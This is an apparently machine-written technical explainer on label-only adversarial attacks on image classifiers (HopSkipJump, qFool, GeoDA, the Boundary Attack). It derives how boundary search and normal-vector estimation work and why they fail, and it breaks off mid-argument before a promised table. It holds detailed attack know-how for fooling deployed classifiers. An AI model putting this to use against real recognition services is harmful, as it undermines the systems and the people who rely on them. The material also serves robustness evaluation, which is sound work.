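# Normal-vector estimation and boundary search in label-only attacks on classifiers: HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA, and where each fails

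## What can an attacker learn from a classifier that returns only a label?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "tiger cat" or "stop sign". Changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network return the wrong category for a picture it otherwise classifies correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and any procedure for producing one an attack.

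Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute which pixel changes push it towards a mistake. A score-based attack needs only the probability the network gives each category. An attacker can also build a misleading image on a substitute network and then try it on the real one. The most restricted attacker has no substitute and sees only the top-ranked label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks in this setting "decision-based"; other authors call them "hard-label" or "label-only". The setting is realistic because some commercial image-recognition services return only the label.

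*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks on classifiers with hidden internals, dates the label-only attacks qFool to March 2019, HopSkipJump to April 2019 and GeoDA to March 2020. All three look for a place where the label changes, estimate which way the boundary between the labels faces there, and use that direction to find an adversarial image closer to the original. Label-only attacks are still being studied, and *GuidedRay* (September 2026) describes most methods as starting from an input that already meets the attacker's goal and then improving it.

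### Images as points, labels as regions

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. The image is therefore a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines the decision boundary using a function S. Its classifier computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable class. An untargeted attack on a correctly classified source image x* accepts any wrong label, so the value of S at an image is the largest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the original class. A targeted attack needs one chosen wrong label, so S is the probability of that class minus the largest probability among all the others. An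 image is adversarial when S is positive, and the decision boundary is the set of images where S equals zero.

The attacker sees only the sign of S. In each query, the attacker sends one image to the classifier and gets back its top label, which reveals whether the image is adversarial. With a thousand classes, the label could carry more information than this yes or no, but these attacks don't use it. Away from the boundary, small changes to the image don't change the answer, so they don't show the attacker which direction is better. Small changes are informative only near the boundary, where they can flip the label.

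Wherever S is smooth and has a nonzero gradient, a small enough patch of the boundary looks like a flat sheet of d − 1 dimensions. The normal at a boundary point is the unit vector perpendicular to that sheet, pointing into the adversarial region. It has the same direction as the gradient of S, which a white-box attacker could compute directly.

The attacker wants the adversarial image closest to x*. The perturbation size D is usually the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The common alternative is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single number. Two perturbations with nearly the same Euclidean size can have very different maximum norms. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, gives a Euclidean size of 3.88 and a maximum norm of 0.01. Changing just fifteen of the numbers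 from 0 to 1 gives a Euclidean size of 3.87 and a maximum norm of 1.

Any image that succeeds in a targeted attack would also succeed in an untargeted one, so the smallest perturbation that works for a targeted attack is at least as large as the smallest that works for an untargeted attack. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 queries per image and reached a median Euclidean perturbation size of 2.30 for untargeted attacks and 38.79 for targeted ones. They suspect that part of this gap arises because the targeted search starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

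### Finding the boundary by halving

An attacker needs relatively few queries to find a point on the decision boundary. The search starts from one adversarial image, which can be at any distance from the source image x*. For an untargeted attack, adding heavy random noise to x* usually produces one; for a targeted attack, any image of the target class works. The straight segment from x* to this image starts in the region of the correct label and ends in the adversarial region, so the label must change somewhere along it.

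Binary search finds such a place. The attacker queries the midpoint of the segment. If the midpoint is adversarial, it replaces the adversarial end; otherwise it replaces the correctly classified end. The new segment is half as long and has one end on each side of the boundary. The search stops when the segment is at most a fraction θ (the search tolerance) of its original length, and it returns the adversarial end. After k queries the segment is 2⁻ᵏ of its original length, so the search takes log₂(1/θ) queries, rounded up.

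Binary search can locate the boundary precisely with few queries because each query halves the uncertainty. On a segment of length 40, ten queries reduce the uncertainty to 0.04, and ten more reduce it to 0.00004. For the Euclidean version of HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues set the tolerance θ to d^(−3/2), which is about one part in 58 million for a 224 by 224 colour image. Reaching that tolerance takes 26 queries, while each estimate of the normal takes at least 100.

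If the segment crosses the boundary several times, binary search finds one of the crossings, which need not be the one nearest to x*. A more serious limitation is that it searches along a single line without testing whether another line would reach the boundary sooner. In high dimensions, a random line usually meets the boundary far from x*. A typical random unit vector has a component of about 1/√d along the boundary's normal. If the boundary is flat at distance r from x* and pixel values are unlimited, a search in that direction meets the boundary at a distance of roughly √d × r, or about 388 times the minimum when d is 150,528.

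### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced what they describe as the first effective label-only attack for natural images and deep networks. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk that starts from an adversarial image. Each step adds a random perturbation whose length is a small fraction of the current D, then projects the result onto the sphere around the source image x* that passes through the current image. This keeps the candidate exactly as far from x* as the current image. If a query shows that the candidate is still adversarial, the algorithm moves it slightly towards x* and checks again. A candidate that passes both checks becomes the new current image. If it fails either, the algorithm discards it and draws another.

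The algorithm adjusts two step lengths as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways moves should stay adversarial. The algorithm therefore shortens that step when the share drops well below half and lengthens it when the share is near half or higher. It also shortens the step towards the source image when that step fails too often, and the attack has converged when the length of this step approaches zero.

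The perturbations it finds are small. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and DeepFool 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, and both of these read the network's gradients. The price was about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, where DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute; at that rate one image would take about eleven hours. (Brendel and colleagues point out that the perturbation becomes almost imperceptible far earlier.)

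The Boundary Attack needs many queries in large part because it makes little use of failed moves. If half of its sideways moves fail, half of those labels only tune the step length. But if a small step in some direction leaves the adversarial region, the boundary must face roughly away from that direction. Chen and colleagues identified the rejected perturbations as a source of the inefficiency. HopSkipJump uses the labels of all its random perturbations, including the failures, to estimate the normal. On 100 ImageNet images with 5,000 queries each, its untargeted median perturbation was 2.30, against 31.95 for the Boundary Attack. At 20,000 queries the gap had narrowed, with 0.84 for HopSkipJump and 2.71 for the Boundary Attack.

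### The shared loop, and why the normal matters

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021), in *SurFree*, describe the main engine of label-only attacks as a repetition of three steps:

1. Find a point on the boundary, typically by binary search.
2. Estimate the normal there, by querying many slightly perturbed copies of the boundary point.
3. Use the estimate to reach a boundary point closer to the source image, either by searching from the source image along the normal or by stepping off the boundary and searching back.

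Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), who introduced qFool in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, report that step 2 uses the vast majority of the queries, and the perturbation does not shrink during any of them.

Binary search onto the boundary and gradient estimation at a boundary point are older than attacks on neural networks. Maho and colleagues trace both to research on digital watermarks from 1997 onwards. In that research, the attacker had a sealed detector and wanted to remove a hidden mark from an image, which amounts to a label-only attack on a classifier with two labels. Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJump very similar to one of the watermark attacks, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

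A two-dimensional example shows why an attacker would spend so many queries estimating the normal. Put the source image at the origin and let the boundary be the line 3x + 4y = 10, with the adversarial region beyond it. The unit normal is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose binary search has found the boundary point (0, 2.5), so D = 2.5. If the attacker instead moves from the origin along the normal, they meet the line at (1.2, 1.6), at distance 2. By Pythagoras, a point on the line at distance t from (1.2, 1.6) is √(4 + t²) from the origin, which is smallest when t is zero. The shortest perturbation is therefore parallel to the normal, and the attacker can find it from one boundary point and the exact normal.

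The same argument works in any number of dimensions as long as the boundary is flat. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) bases its attack on this approximation, citing evidence that the boundaries of deep networks curve only slightly near natural images. The rule depends on the distance measure. Under the maximum norm, GeoDA moves every coordinate by the same amount and uses the normal only for the sign of each move. In the example, this gives (1.43, 1.43), whose largest coordinate is smaller than the 1.6 of the Euclidean solution.

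On a curved boundary the argument holds only locally. The vector from the source image to a boundary point has one part along the normal and one part along the boundary. If the second part is not zero, the attacker can get closer by moving slightly along the boundary in the opposite direction, so at the closest point it must be zero. A boundary point where it is zero is called a stationary point. There, the direction from the source image is parallel to the normal, and no small move along the boundary reduces the distance to first order. Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised HopSkipJump, with access to exact gradients of a smooth two-class problem and suitable step sizes, converges to a stationary point. Targeted qFool is also designed to reach a point that meets this condition.

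That is a weaker guarantee than finding r. If the correctly classified region is an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 3 and the source image is at its centre, the far tips are stationary points at distance 3, while the true minimum is 1. Real classifiers also have several candidate solutions. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended in essentially two different minima, which were at similar distances from the image.

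### Why evaluators care about a stalled search

People also use these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. They take the perturbation size that an attack reaches on each image as an estimate of r, and often report the median, which *AttackBench* (2024) interprets as the perturbation budget at which half of the attacks succeed. They may instead report robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every perturbation up to some fixed size.

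Any error in these estimates makes r look too large. An adversarial image at distance D shows that r is at most D, but not how much smaller r might be. Suppose that four images have true minima of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. At a budget of 1.0, the true robust accuracy is 25%. An attack that stops at twice the minimum on every image gives distances of 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0, so the evaluator measures a robust accuracy of 75%.

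NIST describes a history of published defences that passed weak tests and were then broken by stronger attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the gradients an attacker would follow, cut the success of early gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, until a modified attack restored it. Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks with the Boundary Attack, which reads only labels and so is unaffected by flattened gradients. Distillation increased the median perturbation by about 8% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and about 52% on small photographs (CIFAR-10), after converting their squared distances to distances. The second increase is larger than their phrase "fairly similar" suggests, but far smaller than the protection the first tests seemed to show.

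Label-only attacks avoid that problem but can still stall because of a poor estimate of the normal, a curved boundary or a bad stationary point. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe that high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation cannot distinguish the two. They recommend running several different attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image. This tightens the upper bound but does not show how far it is from r.

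## How do labels reveal the direction of the normal, and how accurately?

Suppose that binary search has found a boundary point, and the attacker adds a small random perturbation to it. If the new image is adversarial, the perturbation has a positive component along the normal. If the image still gets the correct label, that component is negative. A single label therefore rules out only half of all possible directions. To learn more, qFool, HopSkipJump and GeoDA all combine the labels of many perturbations in the same way:

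1. Draw B random perturbations and add each one to the boundary point.
2. Query the B images. Give a perturbation the weight +1 if its image is adversarial and −1 if it is not.
3. Average the weighted perturbations and rescale the result to length 1.

A weight of −1 reverses a perturbation, so after step 2 all B vectors point to the adversarial side. Their components along the normal are all positive and add up. Liu and colleagues argue that the components along the boundary, which point in all directions, cancel out when there are enough vectors.

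In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, an image is adversarial when 3x + 4y is greater than 10, the boundary point is (0, 2.5), and the true normal is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker tries six perturbations of length 0.1.

| Direction of perturbation | 3x + 4y at the queried point | Weight | Weighted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10.30 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | 9.60 | −1 | (0, 1) |
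| (−0.6, 0.8) | 10.14 | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 9.52 | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.96, −0.28) | 10.18 | +1 | (0.96, −0.28) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | 9.60 | −1 | (0.96, 0.28) |

The attacker sees only the weights, not the second column. The average of the last column is (0.52, 0.40), which becomes (0.79, 0.61) when scaled to length 1. Its cosine accuracy c is 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.61, or about 0.96, so the estimate is 16 degrees off. This is accurate enough to be useful, because a search from the source image in this direction meets the boundary at distance 2.08, compared with 2.5 for the previous boundary point and a minimum of 2.

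### Equal lengths, a sphere or a Gaussian

qFool uses random perturbations of equal length. HopSkipJump does much the same, drawing vectors independently and uniformly from the unit sphere and multiplying them by the sampling radius δ. GeoDA adds Gaussian noise, so the lengths of its perturbations vary.

Rahmati and colleagues also justify the estimator differently, starting from Gaussian noise with mean zero and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets how strong the noise is in each direction. If the boundary is flat and passes through the boundary point, the adversarial perturbations are exactly those with a positive component along the normal w, so they follow a Gaussian with one half cut away. Lemma 1 of the paper gives the mean of this truncated Gaussian as a constant times Σw. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, Σ is the identity matrix, so the mean points along the normal and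 has length √(2/π), about 0.80.

The correctly classified perturbations fill the other half of the Gaussian. Reversing them gives more samples from the adversarial half, so the attacker can use every query. Finding the normal then reduces to estimating a mean from a limited number of samples. The lemma also covers noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. In that case, the mean leans towards those directions, which helps an attacker who has reason to expect the normal there.

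For large images, the choice of distribution hardly matters. A Gaussian vector with 150,528 independent components of variance 1 has a length of about 388, which typically varies by only 0.7, so after rescaling the samples lie almost exactly on a sphere. Liu and colleagues describe vectors of equal length in their algorithm and Gaussian vectors in their account of the experiments.

Recent attacks still use the estimator. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which covers classifiers for which some queries cost more than others, describes GeoDA's and qFool's techniques as similar to HopSkipJump's and uses a slightly modified version of HopSkipJump's estimate. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies the same +1 and −1 weights to Gaussian perturbations of a latent representation, from which it constructs the images to query.

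### Accuracy on a flat boundary

Six samples worked well in two dimensions, but an attack on a photograph uses far fewer samples than there are dimensions. The accuracy is easy to derive in the idealised case where the boundary is flat, the boundary point lies exactly on it and the perturbations are independent.

Let u be a random unit vector in d dimensions and a its component along the true normal. The label gives the sign of a, so the weighted perturbation has component |a| along the normal. The squares of u's d components add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. In high dimensions, a is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The average absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average of the weighted perturbations has a component of about √(2/(πd)) along the normal.

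What remains of each weighted perturbation lies along the boundary. It has a length close to 1 and a random direction. When B such vectors are added, their squared lengths add up, so the sum has a length of about √B and the average a length of about 1/√B. The two parts are perpendicular, and Pythagoras gives

c ≈ √(2/(πd)) / √(2/(πd) + 1/B).

When B is far below d, the 1/B dominates the denominator, and the formula simplifies to

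c ≈ √(2B/(πd)).

HopSkipJump's first estimate uses B = 100. With d = 150,528, the estimate's component along the normal has length 0.0021, and the random remainder has length 0.1, almost 50 times as long. The cosine accuracy is therefore 0.021, which puts the estimate 88.8 degrees away from the true normal.

The estimate is still better than a random direction, which has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the normal and points the wrong way half the time. The estimate's cosine is eight times as large, and in this idealised case the estimate never points the wrong way, because its component along the normal is an average of positive numbers. With 100 queries, c typically varies by only about 8% from one estimate to the next.

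The accuracy c grows with the square root of the number of queries, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. The full formula gives the following values for three common image sizes.

| Images | d | c, 100 queries | c, 1,000 queries | c, 10,000 queries | Queries for c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 410 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1,600 |
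| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.20 | 79,000 |

The last column comes from setting c to 0.5 in the full formula, which gives B = πd/6. An attack has to make this many queries again at every new boundary point. This helps explain why *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes attacks of this kind as typically needing substantial query budgets.

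HopSkipJump never comes close to c = 0.5 on ImageNet within its usual budgets. It uses 100√t queries to estimate the normal in iteration t. Rahmati and colleagues report 42 iterations for a budget of 20,000 queries, so the last estimate uses about 650 queries, which gives c ≈ 0.05 on a flat boundary. Chen and colleagues found that the attack converged in fewer queries on MNIST than on the CIFAR images, and that it had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000. They suspect that the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary both matter. The table is consistent with an effect of dimension, although these data sets also differ in other ways.

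### Is the label or the dimension to blame?

The accuracy would still be poor if the attacker could measure a exactly, instead of learning only its sign from each label. Using the exact value as the weight, with B perpendicular perturbations, would give an accuracy of about √(B/d), or 0.026 for 100 queries. Labels give 0.021, about a fifth less, and the attacker can make up the difference with 57% more queries.

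*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) analyses the same trade-off in Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with the search direction. Sign-OPT uses only the sign of each change because finding the sign takes far fewer queries than measuring the change. Its estimate is again a sum of random directions, each weighted by +1 or −1.

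The main problem is the number of dimensions. A hundred perturbations cover only 100 of 150,528 directions, so even perfect measurements along them would recover little of the normal. In two dimensions, 100 queries would typically leave an error of only about 6 degrees.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) reports the same difficulty on real networks. Its attack studies the boundary within a plane, and the normal estimated in the full space is far from the true normal in that plane once projected onto it. The paper attributes this to having far fewer queries than dimensions, even after reducing the number of dimensions. The attack therefore doesn't rely on the normal when it fits a circle to the boundary within the plane. It still estimates the normal in the full space because this shrinks the perturbation efficiently in practice. The paper suggests that the estimated vector may still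 point towards the large adversarial region. The idealised case supports this, because even a very inaccurate estimate points to the adversarial side there.

### What the published theorems guarantee

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, built on HopSkipJump and proved a theorem about the accuracy of its estimator. For perturbations from the full space, the expected value of c is at most

k √(B/d)

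and at least the same expression multiplied by

2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1, where w = Lδ / (2‖∇S‖).

The coefficient k comes from the average size of a. It depends only on the dimension d, lies between 2/π and 1, and approaches √(2/π) as d grows. With that value, the upper bound becomes the simplified formula above. For 100 queries and 150,528 dimensions, Li and colleagues put the accuracy at "only around 0.02", which agrees with the derivation.

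The factor in the lower bound allows for a boundary that bends. S is the function whose sign the attacker sees, ‖∇S‖ is the length of its gradient at the boundary point, and L limits how fast that gradient can change nearby. The image is certainly adversarial if a is greater than w, and certainly not if a is less than −w. Between the two, a bend in the boundary could produce either label, and the lower bound assumes that all of these labels are misleading. As δ approaches zero, so does w, and the two bounds meet. In 150,528 dimensions a typical |a| is only 0.0026, so even a small w weakens the lower bound, which reaches zero at w = 0.0030.

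The theorem assumes that the boundary point is exactly on the boundary and that the perturbations are mutually perpendicular. The algorithm in the same paper draws random Gaussian vectors without making them perpendicular. This makes no practical difference with 100 queries, because random directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but it matters with tens of thousands. The theorem's formula gives c = 0.5 after about 59,000 queries (πd/8), while independent perturbations need about 79,000. At B = d, perpendicular perturbations reach c = 0.80 and independent ones 0.62. The theorem doesn't apply beyond B = d, because a space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions.

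Rahmati and colleagues bound the error in a different way. Their Lemma 2 concerns the average of N weighted Gaussian perturbations before rescaling. With probability at least 1 − p, the distance between this average and the true mean of the truncated Gaussian is at most

√(Tr(R)/N) + √(2 λ_max log(1/p) / N).

R is the covariance matrix of the truncated Gaussian. Its trace, Tr(R), is the sum of the variances in all directions, so √(Tr(R)/N) reflects the typical length of the error. For noise of variance 1, the trace is just under d. λ_max is the largest variance in any single direction. The term containing it allows for unlucky samples and grows as the attacker demands more certainty.

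The paper's appendix contains a small error. It bounds λ_max by about 0.36, which is the variance along the normal, where truncation has removed half of the distribution. The variance along the boundary is still 1, so λ_max is 1. Correcting this hardly changes the result, because with N = 100, d = 150,528 and p = 0.05, the trace term is 38.8 and the other term is only 0.24.

A bound of 39 is very weak, given that the mean has a length of 0.80. The lemma alone can't rule out an estimate that points away from the adversarial region until N reaches about 239,000. The actual estimate is much more accurate than the bound suggests, because the lemma bounds the length of the error and ignores its direction. In the worst case, the error would point directly against the normal. Almost all of the actual error lies along the boundary, where it tilts the estimate but can't cancel the component along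 the normal.

The lemma is more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks. Its bound is proportional to 1/√N for any number of queries N, not just for large N, and Rahmati and colleagues use this to divide a query budget between iterations. The lemma assumes that the boundary is flat and passes through the boundary point, and that the samples are independent. They show that the inequality applies by proving that a truncated Gaussian's tails fall off at least as fast as an ordinary Gaussian's.

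### Random error and bias

When the boundary is flat, all the error in the estimate is random. If the attacker repeats the estimate with new perturbations, its component along the boundary points in a different direction, so averaging the two estimates reduces the error. Bias is the error that stays the same in every repetition, measured as the angle between the true normal and the direction the estimate would approach with unlimited queries.

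Chen and colleagues name two sources of bias in addition to the random error. One is a boundary point that isn't quite on the boundary. The other is the sampling radius itself, because a boundary that looks flat close to the point may bend within a distance δ. Their Theorem 2 limits the bias from the sampling radius. At an exact boundary point, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

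1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

As δ approaches zero, the cosine between the average of infinitely many estimates and the normal approaches 1, which is why the estimate is called "asymptotically unbiased". A single estimate can be much less accurate. On a perfectly flat boundary, the average has a cosine of exactly 1 with the normal, but one estimate from 100 queries on an ImageNet picture has a cosine of only 0.02.

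The proof divides the sphere of perturbations into three parts: a cap around the normal, where every image is adversarial; an opposite cap, where none is; and a belt between them, where the boundary's curvature can decide the label. In high dimensions most of the sphere's surface lies close to the middle of the belt, so even a thin belt contains many of the perturbations, which is why the bound depends on the dimension. The attacker therefore has to reduce δ as the dimension grows, and HopSkipJump sets it to roughly D/d.

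With that choice, the dimension cancels out and the bound becomes 1 − (9/8)(LD/‖∇S‖)². If the gradient of S can change by at most 10% of its length over the distance D, the cosine is at least 0.989. If it can change by 94%, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The bound is cautious, since in 150,528 dimensions the lower bound in *QEBA* stays above zero for sampling radii more than 900 times as large, although that bound applies to a single estimate from perpendicular perturbations, not the average of many.

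A bias matters more when the random error is small. Suppose a bend in the boundary tilts the expected estimate by 10 degrees without shortening it. This multiplies the accuracy, c, by cos 10°, or 0.985. For an ImageNet picture with 100 queries, c falls from 0.0206 to 0.0203, a negligible change. With a million queries it falls from 0.90 to 0.89, and no number of queries can raise it above 0.985.

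A tilt of this size is therefore a minor problem at the query budgets attackers use on large images, where more queries are the obvious way to improve the estimate. On MNIST, where 10,000 queries would give 0.94 without bias, the limit is already close. Only a smaller sampling radius reduces this kind of bias, but it also makes the labels more sensitive to any gap between the boundary point and the boundary.

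## How does an imprecise boundary point spoil the estimate?

The accuracy formula in the previous section assumes that the boundary point lies exactly on the boundary. Binary search returns a point slightly inside the adversarial region, a small gap g away from the boundary. A perturbed image then gets the correct label only if its perturbation crosses the gap. If the sampling radius δ is too small for any perturbation to do so, every perturbed image is adversarial and the labels contain no information about the normal.

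The gap can be far smaller than δ and still cause this. A perturbation of length δ typically has a component of only δ/√d along the normal, so the important quantity is the ratio of the gap to this component:

h = g√d / δ.

On a flat boundary, the share of perturbed images that cross back is Φ(−h), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. At h = 0 the labels split evenly. At h = 1 about 16% of the images get the correct label, and at h = 10 the share is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

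### HopSkipJump's tolerance and radius

Chen and colleagues derive the same ratio from concentration of measure, the tendency of points on a high-dimensional sphere to lie close to its equator. They show that the share of images that cross back is at most (2/h)e^(−h²/2), with d − 2 in place of d in the definition of h. When h is large, this bound is close to zero, so almost no images cross back and the estimate fails. At h = 1 the bound is 1.2, which gives no information because a share cannot exceed 1.

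A binary search over a segment of length D with tolerance θ leaves a gap of at most θD, so h is at most √d × θD/δ. Chen and colleagues set the radius δ to √d × θD, which keeps this bound at 1. Their choice fixes the ratio of the radius to the tolerance but not the size of either, because a coarser search with a proportionally larger radius gives the same bound.

Theorem 2, the bound on the bias from the sampling radius, settles the size. Its error term grows with δ²d². The share of perturbations whose labels a bend could decide grows as δ√d, while the average component along the normal shrinks as 1/√d. The error relative to that component therefore grows as δd, and the cosine falls with its square. With δ proportional to 1/d the dimension cancels out, which gives the Euclidean settings

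θ = d^(−3/2) and δ = D/d.

The search then takes about 1.5 × log₂ d queries, which is 15 for an MNIST digit and 18 for a CIFAR image. For the maximum norm, HopSkipJump uses θ = d^(−2), because a gap can be √d times as long in Euclidean distance as in the maximum norm.

For a 224 by 224 colour image and a search segment of length 10, the sampling radius is 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. The gap between the point found and the boundary is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is also the typical size of a perturbation's component normal to the boundary. At the largest gap, about 84 of 100 perturbed images are adversarial. If the attacker kept the radius but stopped the search with a gap ten times as large, no realistic number of queries would find a non-adversarial image.

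The 16% is a worst case, because the gap reaches θD only if the segment is perpendicular to the boundary. On a flat boundary with D ten times the minimum r, the segment meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so h is at most about 0.1 and at least 46% of the images cross back. As the attack approaches a stationary point, the segment turns perpendicular to the boundary and the gap can reach θD, so the imbalance may be worst near the end of a successful attack.

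### The cost of uneven labels

On a flat boundary, a gap of h multiplies the normal component of the average weighted perturbation by e^(−h²/2). The random component along the boundary still has a length of about 1/√B, so when the number of queries B is far below the dimension d, the cosine accuracy c falls by the same factor. At h = 1 the factor is 0.61, and the attacker needs about 2.7 (e) times as many queries to reach the same accuracy as with no gap.

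On a flat boundary, the gap between the point and the boundary does not bias the direction of the estimate, although Chen and colleagues count it as a source of bias. The perturbations are symmetric around the normal, so the expected estimate still points along it. The gap only makes the expected estimate shorter, so random error can more easily throw off the direction.

Numerical precision limits how much further searching can help. In exact arithmetic, each additional query would halve the gap, so four more would reduce h from 1 to 1/16 and restore 99.8% of the accuracy. But in the example above, the last step of the search changes a typical pixel value by less than 10⁻⁹, while single-precision numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Image files are even less precise because they round pixels to 256 brightness levels.

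### Subtracting the average label

HopSkipJump therefore also corrects for uneven labels after collecting them. It averages the B labels, each +1 or −1, and subtracts this baseline from every label before using it to weight a perturbation. Equation 16 of the paper then divides the sum of the weighted perturbations by B − 1 instead of B, which doesn't change the estimated direction.

Suppose that 84 labels are +1 and 16 are −1. Their average is 0.68, so the adversarial perturbations get a weight of 0.32 and the others a weight of −1.68. Each −1 label therefore counts about five times as much as each +1 label. This proportion is right because a perturbation has to point quite strongly against the normal to cross the gap, and on a flat boundary the average normal component of those that cross is also about five times as large.

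The subtraction removes a random error unrelated to the normal. Without it, the weighted sum contains 0.68 times the plain sum of all the random vectors, which points in an arbitrary direction. The table below gives the resulting accuracy on a flat boundary, relative to the accuracy at an exact boundary point. It assumes that B is far below d but large enough for both labels to appear.

| h | Images with the correct label | Relative accuracy, no baseline | Relative accuracy, baseline | Chance that 100 labels all agree |
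|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.88 | 0.96 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 3 in 100 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | no estimate | practically 100% |

At the largest gap that HopSkipJump's settings allow, the baseline reduces the extra queries needed from 170% to about 45%.

Theorem 3 of the paper concerns the variance of the estimate, summed over all d directions. It states that the baseline multiplies the variance by less than 1 − ψ, where

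ψ = 2(2B E[φ]² − 1) / (σ²(B − 1)) − (2B − 1)/(B − 1)².

Here E[φ] is the expected label and σ² is the variance of a single weighted perturbation, which is very close to 1. The printed formula cannot be right, because with B = 100 and h = 1, E[φ] is 0.68 and ψ is 1.84, which would make the variance negative. The proof uses labels of 0 and 1 and measures their distance from ½. The square of that distance is a quarter of E[φ]², and the printed formula omits this factor of ¼. With it restored, ψ is 0.43, close to the 47% reduction found by direct calculation. The corrected theorem guarantees an improvement with 100 queries only if the expected split is more uneven than about 60 to 40, and closer to an even split there is little to gain anyway.

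The baseline cannot help when all the labels agree, because every label then equals the average, all the weights are zero, and the estimate has no direction. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, a public version of the attack, handles this case as the authors' own code does, according to its comments. If all the images are adversarial, it returns the average of the random vectors, and if none are, it returns the negative of that average. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack* (2019) does the same. This avoids dividing zero by zero, but when the gap is large, the returned vector is a random direction, as likely to point back towards the correct label as away from it. Neither program enlarges the radius or repeats the search before using that direction for the next step.

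Both programs also clip the perturbed images to the valid pixel range and average the clipped perturbations. A pixel that is already black can only get brighter, so the perturbations no longer average to zero. With uneven labels, this would tilt the estimate in the same direction every time, but subtracting the baseline removes that tilt too.

### Too large a radius

If every boundary were flat, the attacker could simply use a large δ, since h shrinks as δ grows. Curvature sets the upper limit. Suppose that the correctly classified region is a ball of radius R. A perturbation of length δ runs almost entirely along the surface, and over that distance the surface falls away by about δ²/(2R). This has the same effect on the labels as widening the gap by that amount, so

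h = √d × (g/δ + δ/(2R)).

The estimate fails when the radius is too small, because of the first term, or too large, because of the second. Both failures happen because nearly all the images are adversarial. The best radius is √(2Rg), where the terms are equal, so a more precise boundary point allows a smaller radius, which reduces the effect of curvature. On a ball, the expected estimate still points along the normal, by symmetry. The tilt in Theorem 2 occurs only when the boundary curves asymmetrically.

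Rahmati and colleagues observed both failures in an experiment for GeoDA. They took one random point on the boundary of an image classifier, queried it 1,000 times with Gaussian noise, and recorded how the share of correct labels changed with the strength of the noise, σ. When the noise was very weak, none of the noisy images got the correct label, because binary search had left the point on the adversarial side. None got the correct label when the noise was very strong either. GeoDA uses a σ between these extremes, where correct and adversarial labels are about equally common. Because the experiment used only one boundary point, it doesn't show how much the best σ varies from image to image.

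Chen and colleagues tested the radius more directly, using a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At every tenth iteration of the attack, from 10 to 60, they compared the estimate with the network's true gradient for radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times the proposed one. The proposed radius gave the highest cosine similarity on average. The baseline improved the estimate further, especially at the poorly chosen radii, where the labels were very uneven.

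The appendix that reports this test defines the proposed radius as 10√d × θD, ten times the value in the main text. With θ = d^(−3/2), this equals 10D/d. If the appendix's definition is taken literally, the main text's radius, D/d, is one of those that did worse. The ball example helps to judge whether this is plausible. The table uses d = 3,072, R = D and the largest gap that the tolerance allows.

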